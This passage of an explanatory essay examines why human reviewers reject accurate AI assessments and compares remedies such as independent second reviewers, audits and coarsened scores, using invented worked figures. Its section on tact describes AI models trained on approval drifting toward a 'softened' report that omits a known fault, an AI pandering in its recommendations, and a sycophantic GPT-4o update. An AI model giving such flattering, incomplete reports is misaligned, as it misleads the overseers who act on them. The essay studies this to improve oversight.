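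The comparison is weaker in other respects. The engineer shades a report for a particular boss, whereas training changes how a model responds to everyone. A manager who wants blunt reports could receive softened ones because other managers preferred them. The remedy differs too. An AI does not need pay to make an effort, but developers use ratings to make its answers helpful, so giving up ratings would make the answers less helpful.

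An adviser may slant its advice even without a reward for agreement. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can reject them all. The two want almost the same things, but the adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the decision-maker even when another would be better for both.

In the manager's case, an AI that expected her to reject a month's work on the migration script might instead recommend a one-day recovery test, which she would accept. Her power to reject recommendations would be enough to cause this, even if nobody trained the AI on her decisions. The model assumes an adviser that plans ahead in this way, so it is not evidence that today's AI systems do so at approval steps.

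### Tact and missing content

In their written rules, developers ask models to deliver unwelcome findings honestly. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as dishonest, and lists selective emphasis as a way of creating a false impression. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asks for a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would apply if the manager began by telling the AI that her project was ready.

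Written rules do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. The withdrawn GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's existing rule against sycophancy, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

The rules allow tact. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing would have helped, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight. Claude has less freedom over what to emphasise when its report is up for approval, because somebody is about to act on it. A tactful report should still include everything relevant to the decision that a plain one would.

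In the next table, the AI starts out equally likely to write each of three reports on the manager's project. The approval rates are invented, and the drift penalty is again 0.05. In the last column, someone with no stake in the launch checks each report for missing faults, and the developer subtracts 0.10 from the reward for the softened report.

| Report | Approved | Share after training on approval | Share with the check |
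|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "Not ready. Nobody has tested recovery, and the migration script drops customer records." | 70% | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| Tactful: "Most of the work is done, but the project isn't ready. Recovery still needs testing, and the migration script drops customer records." | 80% | 26.0% | 66.5% |
| Softened: "Nearly ready. Further checks on recovery and migration would add confidence." | 85% | 70.5% | 24.5% |

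The softened report's sentence about further checks is true, but a director who read only that report would not learn that the script was losing records. Training on approval alone favours the softened report over the tactful one, because leaving out the fault gets a few more signatures than describing it kindly. With the check, the tactful report becomes the most common, but the AI still leaves out the fault about a quarter of the time. Lowering the softened report's reward by another 0.10 would reduce that to about 4%.

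## Ways to reduce mistaken rejections

An employer has to match the remedy to the cause of the rejection, and check that it doesn't also push reviewers into accepting assessments that are wrong. A lesson in probability, for example, would not help if the manager was protecting her bonus. Most of the support for these remedies comes from argument or from tests of advice in general. Two exceptions appeared earlier. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave more weight to sound advice that relied on AI, and a positive summary made harsh criticism seem fairer but didn't lead to better revisions.

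### Reviewers with nothing to lose

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer must meet four conditions: she needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and "fitting intentions" (wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests). The first three make her morally responsible for what happens. The manager could meet those three and still fail the fourth because of her bonus. She would then be responsible for the lost customer records even though she was not an effective overseer.

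Like a bonus, a conflicting duty can be an obstacle. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a human resources manager has to prevent unfairness in an AI's ranking and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Giving the oversight to someone else would remove the conflict.

This argument does not come from an experiment. Möbius and colleagues found a weaker good-news bias when people acted for a robot, but that supports the argument only indirectly.

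Finding a reviewer without a stake is also harder than finding one without a bonus, since the recruiters and bankers interviewed for the European Commission put their company's interests first anyway. The reviewer would probably need a boss who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. In a report on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a proposal by Johann Laux to rotate overseers or limit their terms so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they are checking.

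An outsider will know less about the project and so will meet the second of Sterz and colleagues' conditions less fully. The manager could compensate by giving the outsider evidence, such as Friday's successful recovery test, and leaving the decision to them.

European rules and guidance say little about reviewers who would gain by rejecting an assessment. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not specify how independent overseers must be, and reports professionals' concern that overseers' incentives may favour business interests. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) does ask organisations to examine a reviewer's independence. But the pressures listed in its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, such as a limit on how many decisions reviewers may dispute, all discourage them from disputing the machine. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention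 on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether staff can halt a system without reprisal, but not whether they have a personal stake in the result.

The Act also divides responsibility awkwardly. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the AI's provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. The provider has even less influence over that organisation's bonuses than over the bias.

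### A second look at rejected bad news

For decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a documented way of breaking ties. Article 14 of the AI Act, as quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), already forbids acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. It allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

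Requiring both reviewers to accept an assessment reduces mistaken approvals but increases mistaken rejections. The reviewer in the invented example accepts 70% of accurate bad news. If a second reviewer with the same acceptance rate also had to accept it, and their mistakes were independent, only 49% would take effect. A second reviewer can reduce mistaken rejections only if they can reinstate assessments the first has rejected.

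Suppose someone with no stake in the outcome reviews the 99 unwelcome assessments that the first reviewer rejected, of which 81 were accurate and 18 were not. She reinstates about 79 of the accurate ones (97%) and about 7 of the inaccurate ones (40%).

| Per 1,000 assessments | First reviewer only | With the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 32 | 25 |
| Accurate assessments rejected | 100 | 21 |
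| Net result if both losses are equal (from unrounded figures) | −68 | +3 |

The net result does not include the cost of 99 more reviews. At the costs used earlier ($5,000 for a missed error, $1,000 for a mistaken rejection and $50 for a review), the saving after all review costs would rise from about $10,000 to about $48,000.

In the manager's company, 58 unready projects would launch instead of 137, and 38 ready ones would wait instead of 31. If the AI's verdicts all took effect, 70 unready projects would launch and 30 ready ones would wait. Compared with that, the approval step would prevent 12 unready launches and cause eight more needless delays.

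The second reviewer also lets through seven errors that the first had caught. She would do more harm than good if a missed error were more than about 11 times as bad as a mistaken rejection. She sees only rejected bad news, so she cannot catch the 56 pieces of false good news that the first reviewer accepted. If she had reviewed all 1,000 assessments in the first reviewer's place, at the same accuracy, the net result would have been +33.

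This assumes that the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, so that she recognises accurate assessments as easily among the 99 as anywhere else. That may be optimistic, because the first reviewer may have rejected some accurate assessments after reading a misleading progress report that the second will also read. If she reinstated only 60% of the accurate assessments, the net result would be about −27. She would have to reinstate about 93% for the approval step to break even.

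Knowing that a colleague has already rejected an assessment could also sway the second reviewer. The EDPS report contrasts this sequential arrangement with a parallel one, in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's decisions. Parallel review avoids the influence but doubles the work. Another option, which would take less work, is to mix the 99 rejected assessments with some that the first reviewer approved and not tell the second reviewer which were which.

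### Recording a judgement first

Sterz and colleagues suggest asking some reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's, because seeing the AI's output first can anchor their judgement and draw their attention to evidence that fits it. The remedy therefore mainly addresses automation bias, the opposite of the manager's problem.

An early record could also show what the reviewer knew before receiving an unwelcome assessment. If the manager writes that the recovery test passed on Friday and then receives a "not ready" verdict, the record shows that she didn't invent the test as an excuse for rejecting it. If she cites only the progress reports, an auditor can check whether the AI had read them too.

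It could also make her more stubborn. In Almog's image experiment, people kept more of their own wrong answers when someone was going to review how often they abandoned their answers. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, studied 149 loan specialists who judged applications with help from an AI. In a randomly chosen 90% of cases, the specialists gave an estimate before seeing the second of two pieces of information, usually the AI's. This made no systematic difference to their decisions. But they had no stake in their first estimates and had spent less than about a minute on each application, while the manager has spent weeks on her project.

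### Written reasons and audits

Requiring a written reason for every override should discourage a manager whose only reason for rejecting an assessment is her bonus. It may also discourage one who is right to reject it but can't easily explain why. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let an output stand if they think they have no good explanation for rejecting it.

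Such pressure affected Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS report, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer could spread the burden more evenly by also asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their approvals.

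Later audits also need to cover both good and bad news. The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing all overrides, and separately sampling perhaps 10% of decisions, including both positive and negative outcomes. In the invented example, an auditor who looked only at rejected bad news would find that 81 of the 99 rejections were mistaken and might tell the reviewer to trust the AI more. That advice would make her even less likely to catch false good news.

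A simple random sample of ten per cent of the 1,000 decisions would include about 87 approvals but only ten rejections of bad news, too few to estimate an error rate with any confidence. It would be better to audit all 99 rejections of bad news, along with a sample of approvals. The auditor would also need to find out what was true, for example by running the recovery test, because an auditor who only reread the file might repeat the reviewer's mistake.

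Even a good audit comes after the decision, when the customer records may already be gone. Audits may be most useful for deterring future self-interested rejections and identifying which reviewers to replace. They could also give the AI's developer checked decisions to train on instead of raw approvals.

The checklist also recommends planting anomalies to keep overseers alert. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. Both methods test whether people miss faults. To measure mistaken rejections as well, an employer would have to plant accurate bad news. But the manager can't lose her bonus over a fictional project, so planted cases would show how well she judges evidence but not how she behaves when she has something at stake.

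Override rates are a poor substitute for these measures. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. According to the EDPS report, this could reflect either justified trust or a lack of independent judgement. Targets can be worse, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated data matching to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Its targets emphasised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly.

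### Replacing exact scores with categories

Calibrated coarsening, which Dreyfuss and Hoong studied in an experiment, is a remedy for people giving an AI too little weight. It shows the reviewer a broad category, such as whether the score is above or below a chosen cut-off, instead of the exact score.

Suppose the AI gives equal numbers of projects a 40%, 75% and 95% chance of being unready. The employer wants to delay any project above 33%, but the manager discounts the AI and delays only those above 67%. If she sees exact scores, she will launch the 40% projects. If she is told only that each project is "above 33%", she should infer an average of 70%, so she will delay all three kinds because she can't tell the weaker warnings from the stronger ones.

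Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, when the designer doesn't know what the reviewer has seen, the best cut-off is usually close to the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. In the manager's case, that point is the 33% calculated earlier for someone with nothing personal at stake. The approximation works if a small change in the cut-off would barely affect who follows the message, and if the people who follow it have, on average, seen much the same evidence as everyone else.

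The loan specialists in the experiment had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications from past borrowers, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refusing one that the borrower hadn't. Because the two rewards were equal, the theory recommended a cut-off of 50.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
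|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The recommended cut-off beat the exact score by 4 percentage points, mostly because specialists approved more of the reliable borrowers they would otherwise have refused. Specialists also decided about 7% faster. The other two cut-offs were no better than having no AI.

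Always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving everyone. The AI had seen everything in the application, and the specialists' own readings added nothing to its score. Getting the specialists to follow the AI more closely was therefore likely to help, so the experiment could not show how often coarsening would lead people to accept a wrong assessment that they might otherwise have caught.

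Coarsening an AI's probability estimates is more dangerous when the reviewer knows something the AI does not. A manager who knew that Friday's recovery test had succeeded could reasonably override a 40% warning but hesitate over a 95% one. If both warnings were reported as the same broad category, she could not tell them apart.

The specialists also had no reason to prefer one answer. In theory, coarsening could counteract a bonus just as it could honest doubt, since the bonus in an earlier example also raised the manager's threshold to 67%. Dreyfuss and Hoong leave such conflicts of interest to future research. Their framework would also have to allow for reviewers who respond strategically, for instance by demanding the exact score whenever the news is bad.

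Results on advice in general are mixed too. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, showing three broad levels of probability worked about as well as showing exact probabilities. Participants already gave the AI roughly the right weight, so there may have been less for coarsening to correct. The best cut-off may also differ between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong's model predicts a further gain of 2.5 points from choosing a cut-off for each specialist, and Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment to test such tailoring.

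Encouraging people to question an AI can also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. An employer should therefore find out whether its reviewers know anything useful that the AI doesn't before encouraging them to accept or question its recommendations.

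### What overseers ask for

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops on what would help people who oversee an AI. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists with marking experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. The participants then designed interfaces on paper. They wanted a clear role, more insight into the AI's reasoning and weaknesses, work that felt meaningful, and contact with other overseers.

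The work that reviewers found meaningful was not always impartial. One participant felt bad about lowering marks, because the students would have kept the points if the participant had not stepped in. Another in the same group had a better experience looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. An interface that highlighted those students might make the work more satisfying, but it would draw attention away from marks that were too generous. The Greek teachers described earlier also tended to favor the students.

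Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, to stop overseers from re-marking everything. This would probably reduce mistaken rejections, but it could also increase mistaken approvals, because every mark would stand unless somebody objected.

One group separated finding errors from fixing them. This might help when a reviewer rejects an assessment because accepting it means more work, as happened with the conference referees who agreed with an AI's suggestions but never acted on them. The manager could confirm that nobody had tested recovery without committing to a month of repairs, and someone else could decide whether to delay the launch. Faas and colleagues did not test any of the designs in practice.

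Overseers also need a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their own actions and a crash. If an employer let the manager reject verdicts in theory but made it too difficult in practice, she might sign more of the accurate "not ready" verdicts, but she might also stop looking for the inaccurate ones.
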